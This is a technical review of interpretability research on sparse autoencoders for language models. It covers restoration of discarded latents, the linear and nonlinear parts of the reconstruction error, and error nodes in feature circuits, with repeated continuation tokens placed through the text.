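TopK SAEs allow a simple restoration test, because one can raise $k$ after training. The idea is older than its use on language models. *k-Sparse Autoencoders* (2013) found that image classification improved slightly when the classifier received more latents than the autoencoder had used in training. *Winner-Take-All Autoencoders* (2014) also got better classification by turning off the sparsity constraint at test time. The extra activations evidently contained information about the images. But both papers tested a separate classifier, so their results don't show whether a network that produced the activations would have used that information.

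Gao and colleagues took trained TopK SAEs and changed only the number of latents kept, from $k$ to $k'$. The reconstruction kept improving when $k'$ was slightly above $k$, but became much worse as $k'$ rose further. The language model's loss followed the same pattern in a milder form.

The early improvement shows that the best of the discarded scores contain some of the missing content, at least as measured by squared distance. A similar effect should appear in JumpReLU SAEs. Given the break-even point that Rajamanoharan and colleagues derived, a latent scoring just below its threshold should improve the reconstruction almost as much as one scoring exactly at it. Lowering one threshold slightly should therefore reduce the squared error, whether or not the language model uses the restored activity.

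The later deterioration is better evidence about the encoder than about the discarded content. A TopK SAE's reconstruction loss depends only on the latents that reach the top $k$, so training does little to make the other scores accurate. Gao and colleagues describe the result as a kind of overfitting to $k$, and their remedy supports this. They added a second reconstruction loss, with weight one eighth, that used the top $4k$ latents. The resulting SAE's reconstruction kept improving as $k'$ rose, though it was slightly worse at $k$ itself. Weaker latents can evidently improve reconstruction if the SAE is trained to use them. But the extra loss may also change the dictionary, so the improvement does not show what the weak scores of an ordinary TopK SAE contain.

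The milder effect on the model's loss is harder to interpret. The restored scores may include useful content that partly offsets the errors they add. Another possibility is that the errors mostly change the activation's length, which may matter little to the model. In the calculation above, more than three quarters of the squared error from restoring every false score lies along the activation's own direction, and Gurnee found that shortening an activation without changing its direction barely changed the model's predictions. If lengthening it is equally harmless, raw restoration would damage the reconstruction much more than the loss even if all the restored scores were false.

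Balagansky, Aksenov and colleagues ran a similar test in *Train One Sparse Autoencoder Across Multiple Sparsity Budgets* (2025), at layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B with dictionaries of 65,536 latents. They included BatchTopK, a variant that fixes the total number of active latents across a batch of tokens, so some tokens get more than others. BatchTopK SAEs trained with an average of 128 active latents per token kept improving when the number rose to between 128 and 512. Balagansky and colleagues attribute this to the number varying between tokens during training, which fits the explanation that scores are reliable only where training has used them.

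In ordinary TopK SAEs, they also found that the decoder directions in the reconstruction became more similar to one another as activation rank fell. Restoring more latents may therefore partly repeat content already in the reconstruction. Their test measures only reconstruction, so it can't show whether the language model benefited.

The cutoff between kept and discarded latents can be rather arbitrary. In *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) compared texts with their paraphrases, using TopK SAEs on GPT-2. Of the active latents closest to the cutoff, 94.1 percent were inactive on the paraphrase, compared with 0.6 percent of those farthest above it. The scores just above and just below the cutoff differed by less than 0.01 on 54 percent of examples in an SAE with $k = 128$, and on about 10 percent at $k = 32$.

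A latent can therefore disappear because a few other latents moved slightly ahead of it, even if the evidence for it is nearly unchanged. If latents just above the cutoff matter to the model, many of those just below it should matter about as much. However, Huang and colleagues did not restore the lost latents, and some of them may track wording that the paraphrase changed.

Gao and colleagues say that the top $k$ scores are almost always positive for reasonable values of $k$, but Huang and colleagues find that at larger values the lowest of these scores is often negative. Once it is negative, raising $k$ further restores nothing, because the ReLU sets the additional latents to zero.

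### An experiment that would isolate the discarded activity

None of these experiments isolates the effect of sub-threshold activity on a language model. Smith deleted activations that the SAE had kept. The larger-$k$ tests add back raw scores, without a refit or a comparison with other changes of the same size. As of October 2026, no published experiment seems to combine the necessary controls, although most of the parts of such an experiment already exist.

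The experiment would keep the SAE and the language model fixed. On each token, it would refit the strengths of the latents that the SAE kept to get a baseline reconstruction. It would then add a set number of the highest-scoring latents below the threshold and refit the strengths of the kept and added latents together. The difference between the two reconstructions, $r$, is the restored content.

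Suppose the restoration lowers the squared error from the baseline's 100 to 84. For an ordinary least-squares refit, $r$ then has a squared length of 16, though this is only approximate if strengths must stay non-negative. The main comparisons would be as follows.

| Reconstruction passed to the model | Squared error | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Refit of the kept latents | 100 | Baseline |
| Refit including the weak latents | 84 | Effect of restoration |
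| Baseline with its whole error scaled down | 84 | Effect of simply being closer to the original |
| Baseline plus a random vector as long as $r$ | about 116 | Effect of any change of this length |
| Baseline plus the $r$ of another token | 116 or less | Effect of typical weak activity, unrelated to this token |

Scaling the error down is the most informative control, because a refit with more latents always brings the reconstruction at least as close to the original. For small errors in a fixed direction, KL divergence is proportional to the square of the error's length, so scaling the error down would reduce the divergence by 16 percent. If restoring the weak latents reduced it by 40 percent, they would hold more than their share of what the model uses. A reduction of 5 percent would mean that most of what the model uses is elsewhere in the error.

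In Smith's experiment, deleting weak activations also removes their average. Shuffling $r$ across tokens avoids this problem. If another token's weak activity helps nearly as much as the token's own, most of the benefit comes from a constant background that an adjusted decoder bias could supply. The tokens should come from different texts but similar positions, since part of an activation represents the token's position. Moving the whole of $r$ keeps weak latents in their original combinations. Shuffling each latent separately would also show whether those combinations matter.

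Lengths have to be equal on every token. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Strength Controls Change How Interventions Compare Across Sparse Autoencoder Codes*, show how much such choices can matter. They took pairs of sentences that call for different words, such as "is" and "are", and transferred the difference in a small group of latents from one sentence to the other. They did this with both the encoder's strengths and refitted strengths, then measured how much the effects on the two answers' scores differed.

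When the two interventions had the same total length across the sentence, their effects differed by an average of 0.181 on 304 inputs to Llama 3.1 8B. Matching the KL divergence instead reduced the gap to 0.021. Matching total length also eliminated 11 of the original intervention's 175 reversals of the model's preference, while matching the divergence eliminated none. But on 24 inputs that tested "himself" against "herself" in Gemma 2 2B, matching the length separately at each token gave the smallest gap, 0.012, compared with 0.047 for divergence and 0.085 for total length. On these inputs, the refitted interventions pointed in nearly the same directions as the originals and differed mainly in how their length varied across the sentence.

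All of these refits used only latents that the encoder had kept, so they didn't restore any discarded activations. A restoration experiment also can't match its controls by KL divergence, because that is the outcome it has to measure. Matching them by length on each token is better.

Experiments should measure KL divergence from the original model's output, since the aim is to recover the model's original behaviour. If they measured loss instead, a restoration that undid an improvement like the one in *ScopeSAE* would look harmful. However, KL divergence has zero gradient at the unaltered activation, so the common shortcut of estimating a deletion's effect from the gradient always gives zero, as *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* (2026) points out. The experimenter therefore has to run the model with each change in place.

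The changes must also be made at the tokens where the latents fire. In a task that depended on people's names, an early version of that paper's test deleted latents only at the position where the model gives its answer. Of the 100 chosen latents, 98 had no activity to delete there, because they fired mainly on the names.

KL divergence also makes it more important to test the weak latents together, because it grows with the square of the change in the model's scores. If deleting each of 1,000 weak latents separately causes a divergence of $10^{-7}$, the results add up to 0.0001 whether or not the latents change the scores in the same way. Deleting all of them together would cause a divergence of about 0.0001 if they change the scores in unrelated ways, but $1{,}000^2 \times 10^{-7} = 0.1$ if they all change the scores in the same way.

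A companion test would subtract $r$ from the original activation and leave the rest unchanged, including the remaining reconstruction error. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026) uses this design for latents that the SAE kept. It zeroes a chosen set, decodes the result and adds the original error back, then compares the damage with that from random sets whose latents are active about as often and as strongly. Accuracy fell by between 4.3 and 82.1 percentage points, depending on the SAE and the task. A test of sub-threshold activity would compare the effect of subtracting $r$ with the effects of subtracting random vectors of the same length and the $r$ vectors of other tokens.

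The two tests could give different results. Deleting $r$ from an intact activation may have little effect because the model remains on an activation plateau. In a reconstruction, the SAE's other errors may already have moved the activation to the plateau's edge, where restoring $r$ makes a difference. The weak activity would then be redundant in normal operation but still matter when the model runs on reconstructions.

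The number of restored latents also affects what a positive result would mean. If their directions were random in 2,304 dimensions, refitting 230 extra latents without constraints would remove about 10 percent of the baseline's squared error by chance. The roughly 8,200 latents that score above zero in the interference example could reproduce the activation exactly, including any part that no short sum of features can express. The experiment therefore has to restore a small number of latents at a time and compare them with the same number of randomly chosen latents. It should also report how the advantage changes as that number grows.

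## What the reconstruction error contains

Researchers can also study the reconstruction error without restoring any latents. Engels and colleagues found that a linear map of the activation predicts about half of the error. The predictable half probably contains many features missing from the SAE's dictionary. The other half contains most of the weak activations of features the SAE has learned, along with the SAE's own mistakes.

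### Predicting the error with a linear map

Engels and colleagues studied 329 SAEs for Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. The Gemma SAEs use JumpReLU, and the Llama SAEs use TopK with 50 active latents per token. They used 300 passages of 1,024 tokens from the Pile, a public text collection, and left out roughly the first 200 tokens of each, which SAEs reconstruct more easily. This left about 247,000 activations.

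For each SAE, they fitted a linear map from the activation $x$ to the error $e = x - \hat{x}$:

$$e = \underbrace{Bx + c}_{\text{linear error}} + \underbrace{n(x)}_{\text{nonlinear error}}.$$

The matrix $B$ and the vector $c$ minimise the average squared length of $n(x)$. Engels and colleagues fitted them on 150,000 activations and tested them on the other 97,000, so a good score could not come from memorising the data. They measured success by $R^2$, the share of the variance a prediction accounts for.

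The map predicted between 15 and 72 percent of the error, depending on the SAE. The share was lower for SAEs with more latents or a higher L0. The nonlinear error is the part that no linear function of the activation captures. It isn't random, because the whole error is a fixed function of the activation.

These percentages need a baseline other than zero, because some of the error is predictable for almost any SAE. Suppose an SAE has no overall shrinkage, so that its error is uncorrelated with its reconstruction. Let $V$ be the total variance of the activations and $q$ the FVU, and measure $x$ and $e$ from their means. If we predict the error simply as $qx$, what remains is

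$$\mathbb{E}\,\|e - qx\|^2 = qV - 2q \cdot qV + q^2 V = q(1-q)V.$$

The error's variance was $qV$, so this crude prediction accounts for a share $q$ of it, whatever the error contains. O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby (2025) found in *Resurrecting the Salmon* that Gemma Scope SAEs do have almost no overall shrinkage. They measured the factor that a reconstruction must be divided by to best match the original, and it was close to 1. An SAE with an FVU of 0.31 should therefore have an $R^2$ of at least about 31 percent. Engels and colleagues' fitted figures for such an SAE imply about 61 percent, so roughly half of its linear error needs a further explanation.

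The map that predicts the error must do more than rescale the activation $x$. Gemma Scope reconstructions are 10 percent too short, and a map that corrected only this would predict an error parallel to $x$, with a cosine similarity close to 1. In the paper's own check, the cosine similarity between the predicted error and $x$ was about 0.5.

The remaining similarity between the error and $x$ is not a sign of shrinkage, since whatever the SAE leaves out is part of $x$. For example, if the SAE leaves out a feature that is perpendicular to the rest of $x$ and makes up a quarter of $x$'s squared length, the error has a cosine similarity of exactly 0.5 with $x$. The check is less reliable for shrinkage that affects some latents more than others, but JumpReLU and TopK SAEs don't penalise latents for activating strongly.

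To beat the baseline, the error has to be concentrated in particular directions. Suppose the error accounts for 90 percent of the variance along some direction and the reconstruction for only 10 percent. If the two are uncorrelated, a linear map can predict 90 percent of the error's variance along that direction. Engels and colleagues therefore interpret the high $R^2$ as evidence of large linear subspaces that the SAE mostly fails to learn.

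However, a missing feature may not show up as linear error. In the earlier interference example, other features gave each latent a random score with a variance of about 2.6. A feature that is active at strength 10 on one token in a thousand has a variance of only about 0.1, so a linear map could predict only $0.1/2.7$, or about 4 percent, of that feature's contribution. A latent with a threshold of 6.5 would easily detect the same feature, because a score of 10 is far above the interference. The nonlinear error may therefore include many rare but ordinary features that a better dictionary could represent.

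### Which tokens have large errors

Engels and colleagues also predicted the squared length of the error from the activation $x$, using one weight for each entry. The $R^2$ was between 70 and 95 percent for most of their SAEs, but lower in the first few layers and the last few. Except in the first few layers, these predictions were much better than predictions from the token's identity, the number of active latents, the activation's length or the language model's loss.

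It may seem odd that a linear function can predict a squared length. Suppose each feature $i$ always has the same strength $s_i$ when active and the directions $y_i$ are perpendicular. The squared length of the activation is then the sum of $s_i^2$ over the active features. The probe $a = \sum_i s_i y_i$ gives

$$a \cdot x = \sum_{i \text{ active}} s_i^2 = \|x\|^2,$$

so the prediction is exact. It remains good when strengths vary. For a rare feature with strengths uniform between 0 and some maximum, the $R^2$ is $15/16$, or about 94 percent.

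If the error consists of such features, its length should be predictable in the same way. In symmetric noise, each component is positive and negative equally often, so its square is uncorrelated with its value, and a linear probe that reads it cannot predict the noise's length. Engels and colleagues therefore conclude that the errors consist mostly of sparse features that the SAE has not learned.

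The result may instead reflect differences between types of text. For example, an SAE may reconstruct computer code worse than news, and the activation surely contains a direction that separates the two. A linear probe could then predict a large error on code even if the error were noise. The test also can't detect a feature with two poles, such as male and female, because its strengths could be symmetric around zero.

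Larger and smaller SAEs also mostly have large errors on the same tokens. Engels and colleagues took pairs of SAEs with an L0 of about 60 at layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, and predicted the larger SAE's squared error on each token by multiplying the smaller SAE's by a constant. The predictions were good, though less accurate when the SAEs differed more in size.

On a sample of 100 tokens, the linear error shrank as the dictionary grew, while the nonlinear error on each token stayed about the same. If the nonlinear error indicates how much error will remain in a larger SAE, it should help predict that SAE's errors. In an appendix, Engels and colleagues found that adding the length of the nonlinear error to the prediction reduced the unexplained variance by up to 5 percent, a small gain in the expected direction.

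### How the error changes with dictionary size

For the SAEs at layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B with an L0 of about 60, Engels and colleagues fitted the curve

$$\text{FVU}(W) = 0.186 + 2.708\,W^{-0.317},$$

where $W$ is the number of latents. The nonlinear error stayed close to 0.122 of the total variance at every size. Subtracting it from the curve gives the linear error, which has a part that shrinks as the dictionary grows and a part of $0.186 - 0.122 = 0.064$ that doesn't. Engels and colleagues call the shrinking part absent features, since a larger dictionary can learn them.

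| Latents | Total FVU | Absent features | Other linear error | Nonlinear error | Linear share of the error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16,384 | 0.311 | 0.125 | 0.064 | 0.122 | 61% |
| 131,072 | 0.251 | 0.065 | 0.064 | 0.122 | 51% |
| 1,048,576 | 0.219 | 0.033 | 0.064 | 0.122 | 44% |
| 16.8 million (extrapolated) | 0.200 | 0.014 | 0.064 | 0.122 | 39% |
| No limit (extrapolated) | 0.186 | 0 | 0.064 | 0.122 | 34% |

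Doubling the dictionary removes about a fifth of the error from absent features, so halving that error requires a dictionary about nine times as large. Growing the dictionary from 16,384 latents to about a million reduces the total error by less than a third. More than half of the error that remains at that size is nonlinear, and no larger dictionary would remove it if the trend continued.

The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) points out that predictable structure in the error and a fitted floor are different properties of a reconstruction. The two differ in the table because the fitted floor of 0.186 includes both linear and nonlinear error, and scaling removes only part of the linear error.

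The height of the floor is uncertain, because Engels and colleagues fitted a curve with three free numbers to seven dictionary sizes. Suppose instead that scaling eventually removed all the linear error, so the floor was 0.122. The curve

$$0.122 + 0.189\left(\frac{W}{16{,}384}\right)^{-0.159}$$

has this floor and matches the fitted curve at both ends of the tested range. Between those ends, the two curves never differ by more than about 0.007. Small differences in L0 between the SAEs could plausibly change the FVU by that much. The 0.064 of linear error that supposedly survives any amount of scaling is therefore much less secure than the other figures.

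The nonlinear error stayed constant as the dictionary grew at layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B and layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, the middle layers with the most public SAEs. At layers 5 and 19 of the smaller model and layers 9 and 31 of the larger one, it fell somewhat, according to Engels and colleagues, although few SAEs were available there. All of these figures weight directions and tokens by their variance, so a few extremely large activations can distort them, as *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) and *Deep Latents, Long Memory* (2026) find in other SAEs.

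Increasing L0 reduced the nonlinear error, but adding latents mostly didn't. The nonlinear error therefore seems to depend more on how many features the SAE may use at once than on which features its dictionary contains.

### Where the discarded weak activations end up

Engels and colleagues don't separate out the activity below the threshold, but a made-up example shows where in the error it should appear. Suppose a rare feature, when active, has a strength $w$ that is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 10. Its latent has the right direction and measures $w$ without interference, and the SAE sets the latent to zero when $w$ is below a threshold $\theta$. The discarded part is then $d = w$ when $w < \theta$ and $d = 0$ otherwise.

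A linear prediction of $d$ from $w$ works badly, because $d$ rises with $w$ up to the threshold and then drops to zero. In both cases $dw = d^2$, so for a rare feature

$$R^2 \approx \frac{\left(\mathbb{E}[dw]\right)^2}{\mathbb{E}[d^2]\,\mathbb{E}[w^2]} = \frac{\mathbb{E}[d^2]}{\mathbb{E}[w^2]} = \left(\frac{\theta}{10}\right)^3.$$

| Threshold | Activations zeroed | Discarded part that is linear |
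|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20% | 0.8% |
| 5 | 50% | 12.5% |
| 8 | 80% | 51% |
| 10 | 100% | 100% |

With a threshold of 2, more than 99 percent of the discarded part counts as nonlinear error. If a second feature never exceeds a strength of 2, the same threshold zeroes it every time, so the discarded part equals the feature itself and the $R^2$ is 1. Linear error therefore indicates features that are missing from every reconstruction, either because the dictionary lacks them or because their latents never reach the threshold. When the SAE usually captures a feature, that feature's weak activations fall almost entirely into the nonlinear error.

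The example assumes that nothing else in the activation reveals when the feature is weak. If the feature were usually weak in legal documents and strong elsewhere, a linear map could use the direction for legal text to predict part of what the SAE discards.

A threshold of 2 removes 0.8 percent of the feature's squared length, by the same formula. If every feature behaved this way, the weak activations would make up less than 1 percent of the activation's variance, compared with 12.2 percent for the nonlinear error. For weak activations to account for all the nonlinear error, the SAE would have to zero about half of each feature's activations under the uniform distribution, or about 70 percent under an exponential distribution, in which weak activations are more common than strong ones.

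A threshold could cut that deep. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso estimated that SAEs for Gemma 2 2B need an L0 of about 200. If an activation really contained 200 features, an SAE that kept 60 would zero 70 percent of them. But their estimate is rough and comes from a smaller model, so we can't conclude that weak activations make up most of the nonlinear error. We can only say that a modest threshold would not account for most of it.

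### Introduced error as an explanation

Engels and colleagues propose that the nonlinear error is mostly introduced error. They use that term broadly, so it also includes the weak activations that the SAE sets to zero.

Engels and colleagues assume that a linear map can predict the absent features and the dense remainder but not the introduced error. Under these assumptions, the nonlinear error measures the introduced error, and the linear error that remains at any dictionary size measures the dense remainder. For layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, the introduced error would be 0.122 and the dense remainder 0.064. But they treat the nonlinear error as only an upper bound on the introduced error, because it may also contain parts of the absent features or dense remainder that the linear map can't separate from the rest.

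To test the model on data where they knew the answer, they used an SAE's reconstructions as artificial activations, so every feature in them was one that the SAE had learned. They passed these through the same SAE and removed some of its latents to imitate absent features. They added Gaussian noise to the artificial activations to represent the dense remainder, and to the SAE's output to represent introduced error. The table shows how strongly the amount of each kind of noise correlated with the two estimates.

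| Noise added to | Estimated dense remainder | Estimated introduced error |
|---|---|---|
| The activations | 0.98 | 0.14 |
| The SAE's output | 0.10 | 0.90 |

The method can therefore separate the two kinds of noise, but the test makes this fairly easy, because noise added at random to the output is unrelated to the activation and a linear map can't predict it. The error a real autoencoder introduces depends on the activation, and part of it may be linear in the activation. Engels and colleagues acknowledge that their method would count this part as dense remainder.

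The method failed on another kind of artificial data, in which each activation was a sum of about 100 random directions, drawn from 100,000 in a 4,000-dimensional space. Removing directions from the reconstruction made the estimated nonlinear error rise and then fall, even though the data contained no added noise. Only the linear error should have increased, as it had in the earlier test. One would expect this pattern when absent features share directions with learned ones, as in the example of the feature that appears once in a thousand tokens.

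Engels and colleagues suggest that random directions may imitate real features poorly, and other work supports this. But the failure shows that the nonlinear error can contain absent features. How much it contains depends on a geometry that nobody has measured directly.

In the middle layers, the nonlinear error stays constant as dictionaries grow. This is some evidence that the geometry of real features does not put many of the features missing from the dictionary into that error. If it did, the error should have shrunk as larger dictionaries learned those features. But the error could also have stayed constant because larger dictionaries made more mistakes of their own, which offset the reduction.

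### Training new SAEs on the error

If the linear error consists of missing features, a new SAE should be able to learn them. Engels and colleagues took an SAE with about 16,000 latents and an L0 of about 60, whose linear and nonlinear errors were about equal in size. They trained one new SAE on each error until it stopped improving, after about 100 million tokens. The SAE trained on the linear error reached a fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) of 0.54, and the one trained on the nonlinear error reached 0.59.

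They then had Llama 3.1 70B explain each of 1,000 latents from each new SAE and use the explanation to predict which texts would activate the latent. The latents from the linear error scored about 5 percentage points higher, for both weak and strong activations.

Both differences fit the proposed explanation, but they are small. If one part were made of clean features and the other of an SAE's mistakes, we might expect a much larger gap. An SAE could also explain 41 percent of the variance of the nonlinear error, which is more striking. An SAE with 60 of 16,384 random directions active could explain only about 15 percent of the variance of noise spread evenly over Gemma 2 9B's 3,584 dimensions. This comparison is rough, because real noise might favour some directions and the new SAEs may have had a different L0. Still, much of the nonlinear error seems to have structure that a sparse code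 can capture.

That structure could include the weak activations. Each one lies along the direction of a single feature, and a new SAE trained on the error would receive it without the stronger features that normally obscure it. But the original SAE's false activations also lie along fixed directions, so the new SAE could learn those just as easily. Engels and colleagues didn't report whether the new latents matched old ones, which would have been a first step towards distinguishing repeated directions from new features.

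They also applied the length test to the two parts of the error. A linear probe predicted the squared length of the linear error better than that of the nonlinear error, which they take as further evidence that the nonlinear error contains fewer missing features. But the comparison is uneven, because the linear error is by definition a linear function of the activation, whereas the nonlinear error is what remains after removing everything linear. Weak activations might also pass the test, because a probe can learn which features tend to be present even if it can't predict their exact contribution.

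### How much each part matters to the language model

Engels and colleagues added each part of the error back to the reconstruction and ran Gemma 2 9B on the result. They measured recovery on a scale where 0 percent is the loss with the SAE's reconstruction and 100 percent is the loss of the unaltered model. Across SAEs at layer 20, each part's recovery was roughly proportional to its size, though the linear error may have recovered slightly more.

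Adding one part back is the same as removing the other from the original activation:

$$\hat{x} + (Bx + c) = x - n(x).$$

The experiment shows that deleting only the nonlinear error makes the model's predictions worse. This is evidence that the reconstruction error contains more than missing features and harmless noise.

"Proportional" is imprecise here because Engels and colleagues compared the recovery with two measures of size, length and squared length. If the two parts were perpendicular and equally long, each would have 50 percent of the error's squared length but 71 percent of its length. A part that recovered 50 percent of the loss and a part that recovered 70 percent would then each match one of the measures, so the test could miss a fairly large difference between the parts. They also did not add back random vectors of the same length, which would have shown whether either part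 matters more to the model than an arbitrary change.

The experiment doesn't settle whether the model needs the discarded weak activations, because adding back the nonlinear error also cancels the SAE's own mistakes.

### Better encoders and earlier layers

Some of the nonlinear error could come from the encoder, which chooses the active latents in a single step and lets interference distort their strengths. To test this, Engels and colleagues kept the decoder and replaced the encoder with gradient pursuit. Like matching pursuit, gradient pursuit adds latents one at a time, but it readjusts the strengths of all the chosen latents after each addition. On each token, they stopped it once it had chosen as many latents as the original encoder had used.

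Gradient pursuit lowered the total FVU by 3 to 5 percent but left the nonlinear error almost unchanged. Engels and colleagues suggest that it mainly corrected easy linear errors such as shrinkage. Since the algorithm also avoids most false scores from interference, bad choices by the encoder probably account for little of the nonlinear error.

The more likely causes are therefore the decoder directions and the limit on active latents. A dictionary with mixed directions would cause errors under any encoder. Gradient pursuit used no more latents than the SAE, so it could replace one weak latent with another but could not restore the weak latents as a group. The result therefore doesn't count against weak activations as a source of nonlinear error. Together with the finding that nonlinear error falls as L0 rises, it slightly supports weak activations as a source, although a higher L0 also tends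 to produce a dictionary with less mixing.

Engels and colleagues had more success with the outputs of other SAEs. Gemma Scope has separate SAEs for the previous layer's activation and for the attention and MLP outputs that the layer adds to it. A linear map of these SAEs' reconstructions predicted 4 to 14 percent of the nonlinear error, depending on the component, and 6 to 10 percent of the total error. So nearby SAEs capture some of the content that one SAE misses. An SAE's mistakes are less likely than real content to be predictable from a separately trained SAE, but both SAEs could reconstruct the same kinds of text poorly.

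The SAE's own reconstruction predicted much more of the nonlinear error, 50 percent, but some correlation between the two is unavoidable. As Engels and colleagues warn, the nonlinear error is partly a function of the reconstruction. The reconstruction equals the activation minus both parts of the error, so it contains the nonlinear error with a minus sign.

### SAEs trained on a single domain

If much of the linear error consists of missing features, an SAE trained on a narrower range of text should have less of this error, because it could use its latents for features that a general SAE of the same size has no room for. O'Neill and colleagues illustrate this lack of room with an example from Anthropic's work on Claude 3 Sonnet. The model could name every London borough, but researchers found features for only about 60 percent of them in an SAE with 34 million latents.

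O'Neill and colleagues trained JumpReLU SAEs on about 195,000 medical questions and answers, using layer 20 of Gemma 2 2B and 9B. The medical SAEs explained 15 to 20 percent more of the variance than Gemma Scope SAEs of similar size and sparsity, and did less damage to the model's predictions. Their latents included one for infectious mononucleosis and one for taste sensations. The Gemma Scope latents they show for medical text include ones for the word "often" and for the articles "a" and "an".

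They then repeated Engels and colleagues' regressions on Gemma 2 9B. A linear map predicted a smaller share of the medical SAEs' error, and a linear probe predicted the error's length less well. Training on one domain therefore seems to shrink the linear part of the error, as the missing-feature explanation predicts.

The change in the nonlinear part is less clear. O'Neill and colleagues report a higher nonlinear FVU for the medical SAEs but also describe the nonlinear remainder as smaller. These statements can't both be true of the same activations, because nonlinear FVU is measured against the activations' total variance, not the error. If the reported FVU is right, the medical SAEs captured more missing features but made somewhat more nonlinear error.

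The comparison also favours the medical SAEs because Gemma Scope had to cover far more kinds of text. In addition, the medical SAEs trained on about 49 million of the roughly 50 million tokens in their dataset, so unless O'Neill and colleagues held some text back, they tested the SAEs largely on text they had trained on. An SAE that has partly memorised its data could leave less linear error without having learned general features.

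A related method adds the missing features without replacing the original SAE. *Teach Old SAEs New Domain Tricks with Boosting* (2025) freezes a general SAE, trains a second one on its reconstruction error for text from one domain, and sums their outputs. The second SAE has no decoder bias, so it adds nothing when none of its latents is active. But it trains on the whole error, so it can learn to restore weak activations or cancel the general SAE's mistakes as well as add missing features. A better combined reconstruction would not show which of these it had done.

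As of October 2026, O'Neill and colleagues' study appears to be the only published repetition of the regressions. The evidence for a constant nonlinear error therefore still comes from one group's analysis of the middle layers of two Gemma models.

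## Whether circuits still work without the error

Engels and colleagues showed that adding back half of the reconstruction error improves a model's average loss, but an average over all kinds of text can't show what the error does. A narrower test uses a circuit, a small set of a model's components that together perform one task. Researchers can remove the error from the circuit and check whether the model still performs the task.

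### How a circuit includes the error

Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, built circuits from SAE latents. They trained SAEs with 32,768 latents on the attention outputs, MLP outputs and residual stream at every layer of Pythia-70M, and wrote each activation as

$$x = \sum_i z_i d_i + b_{\text{dec}} + \varepsilon,$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the reconstruction error. The right side equals the activation exactly, so the model computes just what it did before, but a researcher can now change one latent and leave the rest alone. Each latent at each token position is a node of the circuit. The error at each position is also a node, although it is a vector of 512 numbers where a latent is only one. It has no single direction, so nobody can label it by reading the texts that activate it. In these SAEs it made up roughly 1 to 15 percent of the variance.

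To find the nodes that matter, Marks and colleagues used pairs of texts that call for different verbs, such as "The teacher" and "The teachers". Their measure $m$ is the log-probability of "are" minus that of "is". A node's indirect effect is the change in $m$ when the model reads the first text with that node set to its value $a_{\text{patch}}$ from the second:

$$\text{IE} = m(x_{\text{clean}} \mid a = a_{\text{patch}}) - m(x_{\text{clean}}).$$

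Running the model once per node would take too long. Attribution patching estimates every effect at once from the gradient of $m$:

$$\widehat{\text{IE}} = \nabla_a m \cdot (a_{\text{patch}} - a_{\text{clean}}).$$

This straight-line estimate was accurate except in the first MLP block and the early residual stream, where it was too low. Marks and colleagues therefore used integrated gradients, which combines the gradients at ten points between the two values.

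The estimates at one layer and token add up neatly. Let $g$ be the gradient of $m$ with respect to the whole activation, and let $\Delta$ mean the difference between the two texts. Then

$$\sum_i (g \cdot d_i)\,\Delta z_i + g \cdot \Delta\varepsilon = g \cdot \Delta x.$$

The error node's score is therefore the combined effect of everything the SAE left out or got wrong. If the SAE zeroed all 1,000 weak latents in the earlier example, each with an effect of 0.001 in the same direction, the error node would score 1. With the cutoff of 0.1 that Marks and colleagues used in a case study, the error node would enter the circuit, but none of the latents would enter as a separate node. If the effects had random signs, they would mostly cancel, and the error node would typically score about 0.03 and be excluded.

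Scores also depend on the attribution method. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) compared two methods on attention heads and MLP blocks in several models. The two methods' scores on the same text had an average rank correlation of only 0.36. The paper didn't test error nodes.

### Circuits without error nodes

To test a circuit $C$, Marks and colleagues replaced every node outside it with that node's average over the task's texts, which is called mean ablation. The circuit's faithfulness is

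$$F(C) = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)},$$

where $M$ is the full model and $\varnothing$ is the empty circuit, with every node ablated. If the full model prefers the right verb by 4, the empty circuit by 0 and the circuit by 3, its faithfulness is 0.75.

Circuits with fewer than 100 nodes, including error nodes, recovered most of the model's performance on four kinds of subject-verb agreement. Removing the residual stream's error nodes severely disrupted the model and limited how well any circuit could perform, however many latents it included. Removing the error nodes for the MLP and attention outputs did less harm.

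The position of the SAEs probably explains much of this difference. An MLP error is what the SAE missed in one layer's addition to the residual stream, while a residual error is what it missed in the running total. If residual errors are removed at every layer, content can reach the next layer only if the SAE captures it. Consistent with this, substituting a single reconstruction on ordinary text raised cross-entropy by 0.01 to 0.05 for attention outputs, 0.06 to 0.15 for MLP outputs and 0.24 to 0.58 for the residual stream, although the SAEs explained similar shares of the variance at all three.

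The errors alone were not enough for the task, either. Ablating a few latents eliminated the model's performance even with every error left in place, so Pythia-70M doesn't seem to have a complete second circuit for agreement in the error.

A circuit built from neurons instead of autoencoder features may not need error nodes, because an MLP's neurons together account for its output exactly. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, used the same four agreement tasks on Llama 3.1 8B and reached nearly perfect faithfulness with about 200 MLP neurons. Marks and colleagues had needed about 1,500 neurons to recover half of Pythia-70M's performance, but they had counted the entries of the MLP's output vector as neurons. Arora and colleagues instead used the values inside the MLP, just after its nonlinear step. This made circuits about 100 times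 smaller, and a better attribution method reduced them further.

This result limits how widely the signal for subject-verb agreement can be spread across neurons. Llama 3.1 8B has more than 450,000 MLP neurons, and it still chooses the right verb when nearly all of them are fixed at their average activations. But a signal concentrated in 200 neurons could be spread over many SAE latents, because a neuron's output direction need not match the direction of any latent.

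The same concern applies to very small latent circuits. *Scaling Sparse Feature Circuit Finding to Gemma 9B* describes a circuit with fewer than 20 latents and 95 percent faithfulness, found with SAEs placed only at intervals in the residual stream. If a faithfulness test leaves the SAE errors in place, they may supply much of the computation, so only a test that ablates them can show that the latents are enough.

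### Ablating the error and restoring later latents

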